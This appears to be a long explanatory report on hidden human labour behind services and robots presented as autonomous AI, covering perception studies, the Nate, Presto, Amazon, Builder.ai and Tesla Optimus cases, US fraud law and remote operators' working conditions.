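| Christen and colleagues | 55% | 46% | 9 points |

Sampling error aside, the difference can't exceed the total variation distance (TV), so these figures are lower bounds on how much the behaviour differed. They correspond to accuracies of 52% to 55% when human and machine control are equally likely. A better observer might have done well on the same evidence.

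*Can People Distinguish Human and AI Agency in Humanoid Teleoperation?* (Li, Dendo and colleagues, 2026) used the hardware most like that of a product that switches between human and machine control. Its humanoid had a screen for a face and a cloned voice, and either a person or an AI system could supply its speech, expressions and gestures. Fifty people watched eight clips of 5 to 40 seconds online and rated each on a scale from −10 (AI) to 10 (human). The average ratings for human-controlled and AI-controlled clips differed by 0.34 points. The robot could switch between controllers, but each clip had only one, so viewers never had to identify when control changed.

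### When a hidden person plays the machine

In a Wizard of Oz study, a hidden person plays the part of a machine, usually so that researchers can see how people would treat the machine before it exists. *Tools and methods to study and replicate experiments addressing human social cognition* cites work by Kelley from 1983 for the method. The method resembles hidden human labour, except that researchers normally tell participants afterwards that a person was playing the machine.

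Zhang, Etesam and Lim (2025), in *React to This (RTT)*, told 20 adults that six animated characters on a large screen were autonomous, though a hidden operator controlled all six. Participants had a minute to test what each character could do, without speech. In interviews afterwards, eight suspected that an operator controlled at least one character, while nine believed that all six were autonomous. Four people suspected the character that looked human, and nobody suspected the ones that looked like a banana and a toilet. Since none of the characters was autonomous, the study can't show how well people distinguish autonomous characters from operated ones. It does suggest that many people believe what they are first told about a machine, and that its appearance affects how suspicious they are.

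The most direct test of switching also used this method. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Agency During Agent-Avatar Control Transitions in Virtual Reality*, had 24 people interview virtual characters using the same five questions. An experimenter told them truthfully whether a person or a computer initially controlled the character. In two of the four interviews, control changed after the second answer, without warning. Participants' later judgements followed whoever had been in control at the start, and the study found no evidence that participants revised their judgements after a switch.

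The researchers then told participants that control might have changed, played back recordings of the interviews and asked for a continuous rating on a slider. Even then, the ratings did not shift significantly after either kind of switch. But participants liked a character more if a person took over partway through than if the computer stayed in control, so they may have responded to the live behaviour without concluding that a person was now in control.

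An important limit of the study is that it switched between a live experimenter and a "computer" that replayed her recorded speech and movements. A learned policy might differ more from a live operator. Participants also couldn't ask follow-up questions, and with only 24 participants the study could have missed a modest change in belief. Still, a home robot's owner who is told on the first day that the machine is autonomous is in a similar position, and has much less reason to keep checking.

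### Text conversations

People do somewhat better in some text tests, and researchers can analyse the transcripts to see what the judges missed. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran 1,023 games in which an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI system for up to five minutes, then decided which one was human. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games when its instructions gave it the persona of a shy young person who used slang, and in 36% without the persona.

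The 73% shows that the messages differed and people misread the difference, though it is sometimes taken as proof that the two were indistinguishable. Anyone who reversed those interrogators' verdicts would have been right 73% of the time. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested automatic judges on 557 pairs of conversations from the experiment. The human interrogators had been right in 54.6% of these pairs, while the commercial detector GPTZero was right in 89.4%.

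*Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) distinguished a lack of evidence from a failure to use it. More than 3,800 people compared short answers by humans with answers by GPT-4 or GPT-5. They found GPT-5's answers harder to pick out than GPT-4's, but a simple statistical model that used features such as punctuation and typing errors could still separate GPT-5's answers from human ones with 92.5% accuracy, down from 98.3% for GPT-4. People's ability to use the evidence fell much more than the evidence itself, so a poor result from human judges is weak evidence that TV is small.

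The evidence on whether longer conversations help people tell a machine from a person is mixed. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot, 2025) avoided a short time limit, and only one participant mistook the model for a person. People needed more than five minutes to decide. *Who are you?* (2026) describes a much larger game with two-minute chats, in which over 1.5 million players were right 68% of the time overall and 60% of the time when their partner was a bot. But *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), which asked people to recognise genuine group discussions, found 61% accuracy and no significant effect of length. Hager and colleagues also found no simple relationship with length.

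In all these tests, the same person or model wrote all of a participant's messages. A customer-service chat may switch between software and a person, which undermines one of the best tactics for telling them apart. Jones and Bergen found that interrogators were most accurate when they said something bizarre or tried to make the model drop its instructions. In a customer-service chat, a bizarre message may lower the software's confidence and bring in a person. The customer then gets a human answer and may wrongly conclude that a person had been there all along.

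When a worker edits a drafted reply, there may be no single author to detect. Schnell gives the example of his own paper, which passed between him and AI models several times before he settled the final wording.

### Indirect clues

Response time is the clue people mention most readily, but they interpret it in opposite ways. In the study of virtual interviews by Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 13 of the 24 participants took an empty delay before an answer as a sign that a computer was processing. Nineteen took a pause as human if the character seemed to be thinking, for instance because it shifted its gaze. Companies can also adjust delays. Jones and Bergen delayed their AI systems' messages according to length, and Hriscu and colleagues slowed theirs in a similar way.

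Very fast physical reactions are more useful evidence. At the latencies the car companies reported, a signal takes at least a tenth of a second to reach the operator and about as long to return, and a person needs roughly another fifth of a second to react. If a robot's hand stops within a tenth of a second of touching a finger, a remote operator didn't stop it. But an operator may still have been moving the arm when a local safety system stopped it. A slow reaction could come from either a person or a machine.

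Mistakes are a poor clue as well, because remote operators also make them. In *Collaborative Object Handover in a Robot Crafting Assistant* (2025), 13 of 20 participants guessed that a robot was autonomous, citing fumbled handovers that they thought a human would have avoided.

An owner could also disconnect the robot from the internet. If it keeps folding shirts, it can do so without a remote operator, at least while disconnected. If it stops, it may have lost its operator, its policy may run in a data centre, or a safety rule may halt it whenever it loses its connection. A surge in outgoing video is also ambiguous, because the robot may be sending it to an operator or storing it for training.

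An outage can reveal that a whole fleet depends on people. But during the San Francisco power failure, a passer-by could not tell whether a Waymo car was waiting for a worker's answer or stuck in traffic. Observers could distinguish some of the causes only from the company's filing.

A job advertisement for remote operators is good evidence that a company wants them, but it is weak evidence of what they do at any given moment, because the same job may include collecting training data, watching the robot and taking control of it. A company might advertise for operators whether its robot needs help every minute or once a month.

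### Questions that only inside records can answer

Outside observers can establish that a machine sometimes works without a connection, or that its maker employs remote staff. They can also estimate how likely it is that a person controlled a particular movement. But they usually can't be sure whether a person or the machine controlled a single action, such as a robot's hand closing on a glass, because one grasp gives little evidence of who controlled it and only the company knows how often people take over in that situation.

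It is even harder to tell who is in control when control is blended, because different inputs can produce the same movement. In the earlier example, averaging two safe plans sent the hand into the glass, but a policy acting alone on a bad plan could have moved it along the same path. Even sharp video of the hand can't distinguish these cases, just as video of a car can't show what a remote worker advised.

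An operator who only watches leaves no outward evidence, because watching has no effect on how the robot moves. The total variation distance (TV) between the robot's behavior with and without the operator is then exactly 0. If the operator is equally likely to be present or absent, an owner who watches the robot for a year can do no better than a coin toss at guessing which is true. Only a record of the connection could show that someone was there, but as Schnell notes of signed records of a text's history, a valid signature doesn't prove that the record is true or complete.

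## Software and shop services sold as AI but run by people

Customers can observe even less of how an app or ordering system works than they can with a robot, because nothing moves. In the best-documented cases of hidden human labour in software, the evidence came mostly from inside the companies, through staff messages, securities filings and former employees. The hidden people did different work in each case, which is important when judging whether a company lied.

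### Four kinds of human work

An app that promises to buy shoes from any online shop by itself might rely on people in any of four ways. They might do the task themselves, filling in the checkout form for every order. They might check forms the software has already filled in. They might handle exceptions, meaning orders the software fails to complete or is unsure about. Or they might label data afterwards, marking which button meant "buy" in recordings of old orders so that engineers can train the software.

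One way to tell what the workers behind a service sold as AI do is to ask what would happen if they all went home for the day. If they do the task themselves, no orders are filled. If they check the software's results, orders still go through, but with more mistakes. If they handle exceptions, the easy orders succeed and the hard ones fail. If they only label data, customers notice nothing that day, but the software will improve more slowly.

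The amount of work people do matters as well as the kind. If a company has staff handle 98% of its app's orders as "exceptions", the staff are doing the task. But developers of AI systems commonly pay people to label data, so the presence of labellers is poor evidence that a product is fake.

### Nate

Nate sold an app much like the imaginary one. When a shopper pressed "buy" on a pair of trainers, the app was supposed to choose the size, enter the billing and delivery details and confirm the purchase on the retailer's website. Albert Saniger founded the company in 2018 and raised more than $42 million for it. In April 2025, federal prosecutors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment markets, accused him of fraud.

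According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), an early presentation described Nate as able to buy things online "without human intervention". Saniger told one investor that an average order took 10 seconds. In February 2020, another investor asked how often a human needed to get involved. Saniger replied that the automated part succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, and over 99% on the sites that mattered most to Nate's target customers. His answer came with conditions, such as ignoring declined credit cards, but the SEC alleges that contractors, mainly in the Philippines, were completing virtually every order by hand. Both investors put in $4 million within weeks.

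The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York put Nate's automation rate at "effectively zero percent" and the number of contractors in the hundreds (*Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*). Prosecutors say that Saniger restricted access to the internal dashboard that displayed the rate and told employees the figures were a trade secret, so most of Nate's staff did not know how the product worked.

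Investors could try the app, but they could learn very little from a test purchase because the item would arrive whether software or a contractor had ordered it. The main clue would have been how quickly the order was completed. The SEC alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses so that workers could complete those investors' orders promptly.

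In June 2021, an employee confirmed to Saniger in a message that Nate's automation rate was "essentially zero". Nate closed a funding round of about $34 million that month, and Saniger sold $3 million of his own shares. From that autumn, Nate automated a significant portion of its orders, but it used bots, which are simple programs that work only on websites their makers have prepared them for. Saniger had warned investors in a presentation that bots crash whenever a shop changes its design.

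The technology news site The Information cast doubt on Nate's AI in June 2022. Saniger then purportedly said that Nate used people only to assess payment risk, label data, help train the software and complete purchases in "edge cases", according to *The First Real Test* (2026), a review of the case by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. That account made the people who had been doing the task sound like labellers and exception handlers. Nate failed to raise more money and closed in January 2023, and its investors lost nearly all their money.

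Saniger has pleaded not guilty to one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that defends companies in such matters, said in June 2026 that the criminal case and the SEC's civil case were both in their early stages, with a status conference in the criminal case set for 5 November. The firm considers Saniger's the first case over false AI claims to head towards trial instead of a settlement. The allegations remain unproven, although they are unusually specific and cite written messages.

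### Presto Automation

The evidence against Presto Automation is firmer, because the company eventually corrected its own claims. Presto sold Presto Voice, a system that takes orders at drive-through restaurants. The company said in five registration statements, which companies file when they offer securities to the public, that the product eliminated human order-taking.

The SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2025) describes how restaurants took orders using Presto's own technology. A driver spoke, software turned the speech into text, and a worker in a country such as the Philippines or India read the text and entered the order. Software then turned the confirmation into audio for the driver, who never heard the worker. The original version, which Presto introduced in September 2022, could not process an order without a worker. A newer version, on trial from June 2023,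 could complete some orders alone, but workers still entered about 70% of orders.

Presto told investors that its "non-intervention" rate exceeded 95%, but it counted only interventions by restaurant staff. If off-site workers entered all 100 of a restaurant's orders and its staff stepped in on five, the rate would still be 95%. When Presto later published an average for the restaurants using its own technology, the rate was only 85%, even by this measure. In January 2023, one executive had complained internally that the company was advertising its accuracy while the "AI is doing NONE of the work".

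Presto's largest customer used a different system, which came from a supplier called Hi Auto but which Presto's filings presented as Presto's own. Presto's executives knew that human agents supported Hi Auto's system to some extent, but the SEC found that the company did not understand in detail how much human work was involved.

Presto began correcting its filings after it learned that the SEC was investigating. On 17 November 2023 it disclosed that over 70% of orders needed a human agent. This figure still understated the company's reliance on people. Four weeks later, Presto said it came from the few locations trying the newer version, and that people had to help with every order at the large majority of the others.

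In January 2025, Presto agreed to an order to stop breaking the law, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The SEC (2025) imposed no fine, citing the company's cooperation and corrections. It also considered Presto's finances, which were presumably poor, since Nasdaq had suspended trading in its shares five months earlier.

### Amazon's Just Walk Out

In shops with Amazon's Just Walk Out system, customers take goods from the shelves and leave without stopping at a till. Cameras and other sensors track what each person picks up, and the receipt arrives later. During that delay, someone could review a recording without the customer noticing.

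In May 2023, The Information reported that Amazon had employed more than 1,000 people in India on its cashier-free store system as of mid-2022. Their work included labelling images and video for training and double-checking some transactions. Amazon disputed the number of staff but accepted that they did both kinds of work. *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*, an article that draws on the same reporting, gives the best-known figure of about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales, against a target of 20 to 50.

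Few people paid attention until April 2024, when Amazon said it would remove the system from its US grocery stores. The story then spread in a cruder form, in which workers in India watched shoppers on camera and rang up their purchases. In The Information's *What's Behind Headlines About Amazon's 'Just Walk Out' Feature*, Theo Wayt, who broke the original story, complained about the distortion. He told the radio station KUOW that the technology was advanced but still needed many people in India to supply its training data.

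Amazon (2024) responded that its staff label data and "don't watch live video of shoppers to generate receipts". This does not rule out people checking recordings, and Dilip Kumar, one of the system's inventors, confirmed that they do in an interview with Del Rey (2024), *Amazon's co-inventor of 'Just Walk Out' tech*. Before receipts go out, workers review a small sample of videos to measure accuracy. They may also verify purchases when the software's confidence falls below a threshold. Kumar said that the vast majority of receipts involve no human review, but he would not give a percentage.

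When Del Rey asked about the 700 reviews, Kumar said the number sounded high but didn't rule it out. He said Amazon had labelled a significant portion of early transactions in its large stores to train the software, and had not done so while preparing receipts. Much of the dispute is therefore about when workers did the reviews. If they did them after customers had been billed, it was a large training effort, but if Amazon couldn't bill anyone until the reviews were done, the software was not yet working well enough to run a shop. The public evidence doesn't show which is closer to the truth, or how many sales the 700 reviews covered, since one sale could need several.

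Amazon decided in January 2026 to close its Go and Fresh shops, where it had developed and used Just Walk Out. Amazon said the system was by then running in more than 360 locations owned by other companies, up from about 140 in April 2024. Anything like 700 reviews per 1,000 sales would make each new shop expensive to serve, so this growth is modest evidence that the system no longer needs that much labour, though only Amazon's own figures could confirm it.

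### Builder.ai and EvenUp

Builder.ai, a London start-up backed by Microsoft, sold custom apps and promoted an AI assistant called Natasha. When the company collapsed in 2025, news outlets around the world reported that Natasha was 700 engineers in India pretending to be software.

Orosz (2025, *The Pulse #137*) was among those who had repeated the story that Builder.ai faked its AI with 700 engineers, and he published a correction after talking to former engineers at the company. His fuller account in The Pragmatic Engineer, *Builder.ai did not "fake AI with 700 engineers"*, describes two separate operations. A team of about 15 engineers built a code generator that used commercial language models, including GPT and Claude. Outsourcing firms supplied between 500 and 1,000 developers in several countries, who built apps for customers using Builder.ai's tools. The Financial Times traced the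 story of the 700 engineers to a post on X by a self-described crypto enthusiast.

Orosz also argues that the supposed deception would have made little sense, because a person might need 10 to 30 minutes to write code that a customer expected almost immediately, and by 2024 a language model could write it faster and more cheaply. The engineers he interviewed feared for their careers and so had an interest in clearing their names. But their account includes details of the software that would be hard to invent, and Orosz's argument about speed is convincing for 2024.

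It is less convincing for the company's early years, before language models could write much useful code. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that the company, then called Engineer.ai, relied on human engineers for most of the work it attributed to AI. By 2021, the company was advertising that Natasha and a "network of geeks" would build customers' apps. Customers who read that knew people were involved, though they may still have overestimated how much the software did.

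The allegations that brought Builder.ai down concerned its revenue. According to the Financial Times, the company cut its estimate of 2024 sales from $220 million to about $55 million, and its 2023 figure from $180 million to about $45 million. It had apparently overstated sales to investors about fourfold in both years. The story about fake AI was less well supported but easier to repeat, and it drew attention away from the revenue allegations.

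EvenUp, which prepares compensation demands for personal-injury lawyers, is harder to classify. Business Insider reported in 2024 that, according to former employees, people had done much of the work that the company promoted as automated. EvenUp responded that it combined AI with human staff to ensure accuracy. The former employees described people doing the task while the company described people checking it, and both accounts could fit someone who rewrote most of a poor draft from the software. Without records of the edits, an outsider can't tell how much of the work was correcting the software's draft and how much was writing new text.

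| Service | Doing the task | Checking results | Handling exceptions | Labelling afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nate, to mid-2021 | Nearly every order, prosecutors allege | Not reported | Founder's later explanation | Founder's later explanation |
| Presto's own technology | Every order at first; about 70% in the newer version | Yes | Plausible only for the newer version | Not reported |
| Just Walk Out | No good evidence | A small sample, Amazon says | Purchases with low confidence | Yes, on a large scale |
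| Builder.ai | Yes, and publicly advertised by 2021 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| EvenUp | Much of it, former staff say | Yes, the company says | Unclear | Unclear |

### What the law requires

Using people to do a computer's job is generally legal in the United States. Any offence lies in what a company says about it, and prosecutors and regulators rely on general laws against deception. These laws all require the false claim to be material, which roughly means important enough to affect a reasonable person's decision.

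| Law | Who can bring a case | Required state of mind | Must a victim have lost money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud, Rule 10b-5 | SEC, prosecutors, investors who traded | Knowing or reckless; wilful for a crime | Only in investors' own lawsuits |
| Securities Act, Section 17(a)(2) | SEC | Negligence is enough | No, but the defendant must have obtained money or property |
| Wire fraud | Prosecutors | Intent to defraud | No, but the scheme must aim at money or property |
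| FTC Act, Section 5 (deception) | Federal Trade Commission | None | No |

Rule 10b-5 applies to shares in private start-ups as well as listed companies, so it covers Nate. The SEC has to show that Saniger's statements were false and material, that he made them in connection with the sale of shares, and that he at least recklessly disregarded the truth. The regular updates he received from engineers and the message about a rate of "essentially zero" are important evidence on that last point. The prosecutors have to meet a higher standard of proof, because a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

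In Presto's case, the SEC relied on Section 17(a)(2), which requires proof of negligence but not of intent to deceive investors. Internal messages nevertheless show that several executives knew the figures were likely to mislead. The SEC also faulted Presto for having no established process to check that its filings were accurate.

Precise claims are the riskiest for a company because an investigator can check a figure such as "over 95%" against the records. Quinn Emanuel advises companies to take particular care with such figures. By contrast, an Amazon executive once compared the technology behind Just Walk Out to "magic", which a court would probably treat as ordinary sales talk.

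Saying nothing is much safer legally than making a false statement. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements, although a half-truth can. Waymo withheld its intervention rate as a trade secret, and prosecutors say Saniger gave his employees the same explanation. Withholding a number is not fraud in itself, but Saniger is accused of giving investors a false one.

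Wire fraud is a scheme to obtain money or property by deception, using electronic communications across state or national borders. It could in principle cover customers who paid for an AI service and received a human one, because it does not require a sale of shares. The Supreme Court made such a case easier in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), when it upheld fraud convictions without proof that the defendants meant to cause a financial loss. A customer who paid a fair price and got the right shoes might therefore still count as a victim. But prosecutors would have to persuade a jury that the customer cared whether a person or software had filled in the form.

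The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, does not need to prove that a company intended to deceive. Under its rules, a claim is deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably. The agency presumes that a company's explicit claims about its product are material. An advertisement saying that software alone will place orders would be a plausible target if contractors were placing the orders.

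### Why investors have been better protected than users

On paper, the law strongly protects users of a fake AI product, but the Nate and Presto cases were about investors. Fortune's *The Justice Department has indicted the former CEO of a shopping app* (2025) notes that Nate told both customers and investors that AI did the work, yet the charges describe a scheme to defraud investors. The SEC's order against Presto also does not mention compensation for restaurants or drivers.

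The size of the losses is part of the explanation. Nate's two early investors put in $4 million each and got nothing back, while its shoppers mostly received what they had ordered. The shoppers' losses are harder to see and to value in dollars. Contractors completed purchases that required billing and delivery details, so they probably handled information that shoppers thought they were giving only to software. A drive-through customer at a restaurant using Presto lost even less, and was perhaps harmed only by not knowing that someone abroad was reading the order.

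Dealings with investors also leave better evidence than dealings with customers. Investors ask direct questions before they pay, as Nate's did about its failure rate, and keep the written answers. Public companies must file regular reports and correct misleading ones, which is how the extent of Presto's human labour became known. Someone ordering a burger has no similar chance to ask how the system works, and Presto had no general duty to tell customers how often people intervened.

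Investors also have stronger remedies than consumers. Investors who bought shares because of a false statement can sue under Rule 10b-5, but consumers cannot sue under the FTC Act. They have to rely on the FTC or on state consumer laws, and few people will go to court over a small fee. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court removed the FTC's usual route for recovering consumers' money. The agency can still seek repayment in other ways, but these are slower or apply to fewer cases.

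The FTC has acted on false claims about AI. In 2024 it accused DoNotPay, which sold subscriptions to "the world's first robot lawyer", of never testing whether its product performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers. Its software allegedly could not do what the company promised. If hidden workers had produced good legal documents instead, subscribers would have had much less to complain about and might never have contacted the FTC.

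Customers have fared somewhat better when the product was itself an investment service, because the SEC oversees such services. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid penalties of $225,000 and $175,000 after the SEC found that they had misled clients and potential clients by advertising AI capabilities they did not have.

Even investors have had to rely mainly on enforcement after their money was gone. The SEC sued Saniger more than two years after Nate closed. It is asking the court to make him give up his profits and pay penalties, but those profits include only about $3 million from his own share sales, a small part of what investors lost.

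## Robots presented as autonomous while people steer them

On 10 October 2024 Tesla unveiled a driverless taxi at "We, Robot", an event near Los Angeles. Several of the company's Optimus humanoid robots mingled with the guests, served drinks and played rock, paper, scissors. Guests could watch the robots from a few feet away, but many people learned only afterwards that Tesla employees had been helping to operate them.

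### What Tesla told people about Optimus

At Tesla's "We, Robot" event, chief executive Elon Musk told the audience that Optimus was "not a canned video" and that the robots would "walk among you", according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk shows off bartending robots at a recent Tesla event*. Both statements were true, but Benzinga's *Tesla's Optimus Robots Were Remotely Assisted By Humans At 'We, Robot' Event* points out that he did not mention the robots' remote operators.

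Some guests learned by asking that humans were assisting the robots. *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) quotes the reply from one robot: "Today, I'm assisted by a human; I'm not yet fully autonomous." The voice was presumably an operator's. If so, the operator was more open than Musk had been on stage.

Control was probably split within each robot: software may have moved its legs while a person supplied its conversation. In Business Standard's *How Tesla's robots delivered drinks and smiles, but were 'not machines'*, the technology commentator Robert Scoble says an engineer told him that AI controlled the walking. TelecomLive's *Tesla's optimus bots remotely operated by humans at recent cybercab event* reports that Bloomberg's unnamed sources also said the robots could walk without external control, but that staff elsewhere oversaw many of the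 interactions with guests.

Guests disagreed about whether people were controlling the robots behind the bar. In a post quoted by TechSpot, one guest wrote that these robots were not remotely controlled and looked "much more robotic" than the others. But Scoble said a person was assisting the robot that made his drink, and PC Gamer cites a report that employees controlled the bartending robot throughout. If they are right, the guest mistook clumsy remote control for autonomous operation.

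TechSpot found that many attendees did not feel misled, but an angry viewer quoted in Entrepreneur's *'Not Yet Fully Autonomous'* said Tesla had misled the millions of people who watched the livestream. The difference is understandable, since only guests could question a robot. Tesla had not responded to the reports when Entrepreneur published its article. The Los Angeles Times reported that Tesla may have used operators because Musk asked late for the robots to join the event. That might explain why Tesla needed operators, but not why Musk didn't mention them in his speech.

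In October 2025 Elon Musk described a video of Tesla's Optimus robot practising martial arts as "AI, not tele-operated", and said nobody was controlling the robot when it sparred with an actor at a film premiere. Two months later, at a Tesla event in Miami, an Optimus handing out water knocked over some bottles, raised both hands towards its head and fell backwards. Online commentators thought the movement looked like an operator taking off a virtual-reality headset.

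Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that nobody outside Tesla knows what happened. A live operator is the simplest explanation. But Tesla has trained its robots using workers in headsets, and a policy could have copied the gesture if engineers left the end of a session in the training data. Even proof of an operator in Miami would not show that Musk's claims about October were false, because a company can run the same robot in different ways on different days.

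### What the labels on robot videos show

People who watch a video see only what its maker chooses to film and write. Just Tech describes a race in which two engineers supported a frame around a humanoid robot in case the robot fell, while two more steered it by keyboard and remote control. The person filming stayed close to the team, but only the robot appeared in the shot.

A label could tell viewers whether a person is steering the robot in a video. On 28 October 2026, Token Runner checked ten videos from six robot makers for such labels and reported the results in *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026). All three Figure videos had labels stating that the robot was autonomous, and one AGIBOT video was partly labelled. Three videos from Boston Dynamics, one from Unitree and one from UBTECH had no label. Token Runner left a 1X video unclassified because it had no captions.

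Ten videos are too few to give a rate for the industry, especially when two companies account for six of them. Token Runner also seems to have relied on captions and accompanying text, so it could have missed labels that appear only in the picture. 1X's chief executive, for example, said that on-screen text in a video of its NEO home robot marked the fully autonomous actions. Token Runner's broader claim that none of the ten videos discloses when a person is steering is therefore doubtful for at least the one video it could not check.

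The count still shows how often viewers have no evidence of whether a person is steering the robot. In Ars Technica's *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet*, Dipam Patel, a robotics researcher at Purdue University, advises people to be very sceptical of a robot's autonomy unless the company or a research paper explicitly states it. Unitree labelled one post "Fully Autonomous" in September 2026 but did not label the launch of its H2-X robot that way the next month. That inconsistency gives some reason for suspicion, but Token Runner could not confirm whether a person steered the robot in the launch film.

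A robot without an operator may also be doing something much simpler than it appears. In *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can't multitask*, Chris Matthieu of RealSense, which makes cameras for robots, says most humanoids people see are either remotely operated or limited to very specific paths and chores. A robot could perform a rehearsed dance without an operator and still be unable to decide how to clear a table. Calling the dance autonomous would be accurate, but a buyer would learn little from it about whether the robot could do housework.

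Even an accurate label does not show how often a robot succeeds. In September 2026, Figure published a test in which its robot attempted tasks in 30 homes it had never seen. The robot succeeded in 56% of attempts with a new kind of preliminary training on videos of people, and in 9% without it. Figure counted an attempt as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. This is the company's own test, but it is far more informative than a video of one success because it shows how often the robot failed.

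### The case for remote control

A remotely controlled demonstration can be good evidence about a robot's hardware. The robot needs hands that can hold a cup and motors that can keep it upright, whoever chooses its movements. The demonstration is misleading if the audience mistakes the operator's judgement for the robot's.

Many companies show remote control openly. Honda demonstrated an AI-assisted "avatar" robot at a Japanese technology fair in October 2026 as a way for people to do hands-on work from a distance, according to Ubergizmo's *Honda Demonstrates Its AI-Assisted Avatar Robot at CEATEC 2026* (2026). In Tokyo, people with the paralysing disease ALS operate robots that serve customers in a café. The café exists partly to give them work, so hiding the operators would defeat its purpose. The robots' developer, Kentaro Yoshifuji, wants remote workers to do other jobs too, such as checking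 in airline passengers, according to Logic's *The Body Shop*.

Companies also argue that remote control is temporary while the software improves, and Japanese convenience stores provide some support for this. In 2020 the chains Lawson and FamilyMart tried a robot that a person controlled with a headset and special gloves, according to a CNN passage quoted in Superpunch's *From 2020, an article about remotely operated humanoid robots stacking shelves* (2024). Robots from the Tokyo start-up Telexistence now restock shelves in both chains, and remote workers step in about 4% of the time.

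Rudin accepts the argument for narrow, repetitive tasks in controlled places, such as stacking drinks, but doubts that it applies to robots meant to do anything in any home. By his estimate, the datasets collected through remote operation are more than 100,000 times smaller than those behind today's language and vision models, and every new shelf or door handle requires more demonstrations. He wants companies to publish evidence that their dependence on people is falling. That is a reasonable request even from a competitor, because hours of recordings and numbers of demonstrations measure how much work people have done. Both could rise for years while the robots still need just as much help.

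Low wages give companies another reason to use remote operators. The Miami Herald's *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* reports that Gatsby, a cleaning service in San Francisco, has cleaned a US home with a robot steered by someone in Mexico. If that becomes cheaper than hiring a local cleaner, a company could profit from it indefinitely, even if the software never improves.

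### The operators' work

A February 2026 article in MIT Technology Review argued that the humanoid industry depends on far more human labour than its demonstrations suggest. DigiconAsia's *Academic report reveals hidden human labor in humanoid-robot demos* (2026) summarises the article, which covered both people who steer robots live and low-paid workers who do the quite different job of producing training data.

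The best-documented operators work for Astro Robotics in Manila. They keep a round-the-clock watch on Telexistence's robots in the back rooms of more than 300 Tokyo shops. When a robot drops a can, an operator may put on a headset and use joysticks to retrieve it, according to a Rest of World report quoted in Human Progress' *Japanese convenience stores are hiring robots run by workers in the Philippines*. Outsource Accelerator's *Filipinos steer Japan's robots as AI jobs move offshore*, which draws on the same report, says each operator manages up to 50 robots and earns about $250 to $315 a month, similar to a call-centre agent's pay. That is roughly $1.40 to $1.80 an hour for a 40-hour week.

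Fifty robots per person is probably a maximum. Astro Robotics has about 60 workers. If they all supervise robots for 40 hours a week, an average of 14 are on duty at any moment, and with 300 robots each would supervise about 21. Each may have many more at busy times or when someone is ill.

In California, the start-up Encord employs people to produce recordings for robot makers. Fernando Flores, a senior robotic pilot, may spend eight hours a day making a pair of robot arms pour the same cup of coffee. He checks for spills, tips the coffee back into the pot by hand and starts again. His colleagues open and close refrigerator doors, sort cutlery or plug cables into a server rack. Encord charges clients up to $1,000 an hour for this data.

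Flores usually deletes the recording when he spills. This makes the data cleaner but discards the kind of mistakes that DAgger and live corrections are designed to learn from. Encord plans to open a centre for remote operators who will help working robots when the robots make mistakes. Its co-founder Ulrik Hansen said the work could move to cheaper places, abroad or in the American Midwest, once the patterns of failure are clear.

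| Work | Place | Pay | Reported strain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising shop robots for Astro Robotics | Manila | $250–315 a month | Sickness from headsets; insecure jobs |
| Operating or training Optimus for Tesla | United States | $25–48 an hour | Neck and back pain; motion sickness |
| Repeating household tasks for Encord | California | Not reported | Discomfort from repetition |
| Steering factory robots for Tutor Intelligence | Boston, Mexico and the Philippines | Not reported | Not reported |

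DigiconAsia credits the figures for Tesla to MIT Technology Review, whose article does not contain them. But the pay matches a job advertisement that Tesla published in 2024 for "data collection operators", who had to walk for more than seven hours a day in a motion-capture suit and a headset. Some of these workers may therefore have been recording their own movements rather than steering a robot.

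Headsets can give operators cybersickness, a form of motion sickness that people feel when their eyes register movement but their inner ear does not. A delay between turning the head and seeing the robot's camera turn can make it worse. Operators in Manila may suffer less from it than someone who steers a humanoid all day, because they use the headset only for certain repairs.

Telexistence's robots collect data as they work, so their operators also help to train software that may replace them. Rudin argues that operators deserve to know whether full autonomy is the goal. Someone deciding whether to stay in the job would want to know, though a company may not be able to say honestly when the robots will be fully autonomous.

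There is less evidence about whether operators may tell others what they do. An Optimus operator apparently answered a guest truthfully, and Flores gave an interview under his own name. But Encord would not name most of its clients, so Flores may be free to describe pouring coffee but not to name the company whose robot will learn from it. None of the published accounts sets out what the workers' contracts forbid.

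### Why people make mistakes when they watch machines

Lionel Robert, a robotics professor at the University of Michigan, describes the Manila operator as "the watcher of the machine". Psychologists have studied this kind of work since the Second World War, when radar operators missed signals late in their shifts. In experiments published in 1948, Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial in small, regular steps. They had to press a key when it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance, and they missed about 16% of these jumps in the first half-hour and 26% in the second.

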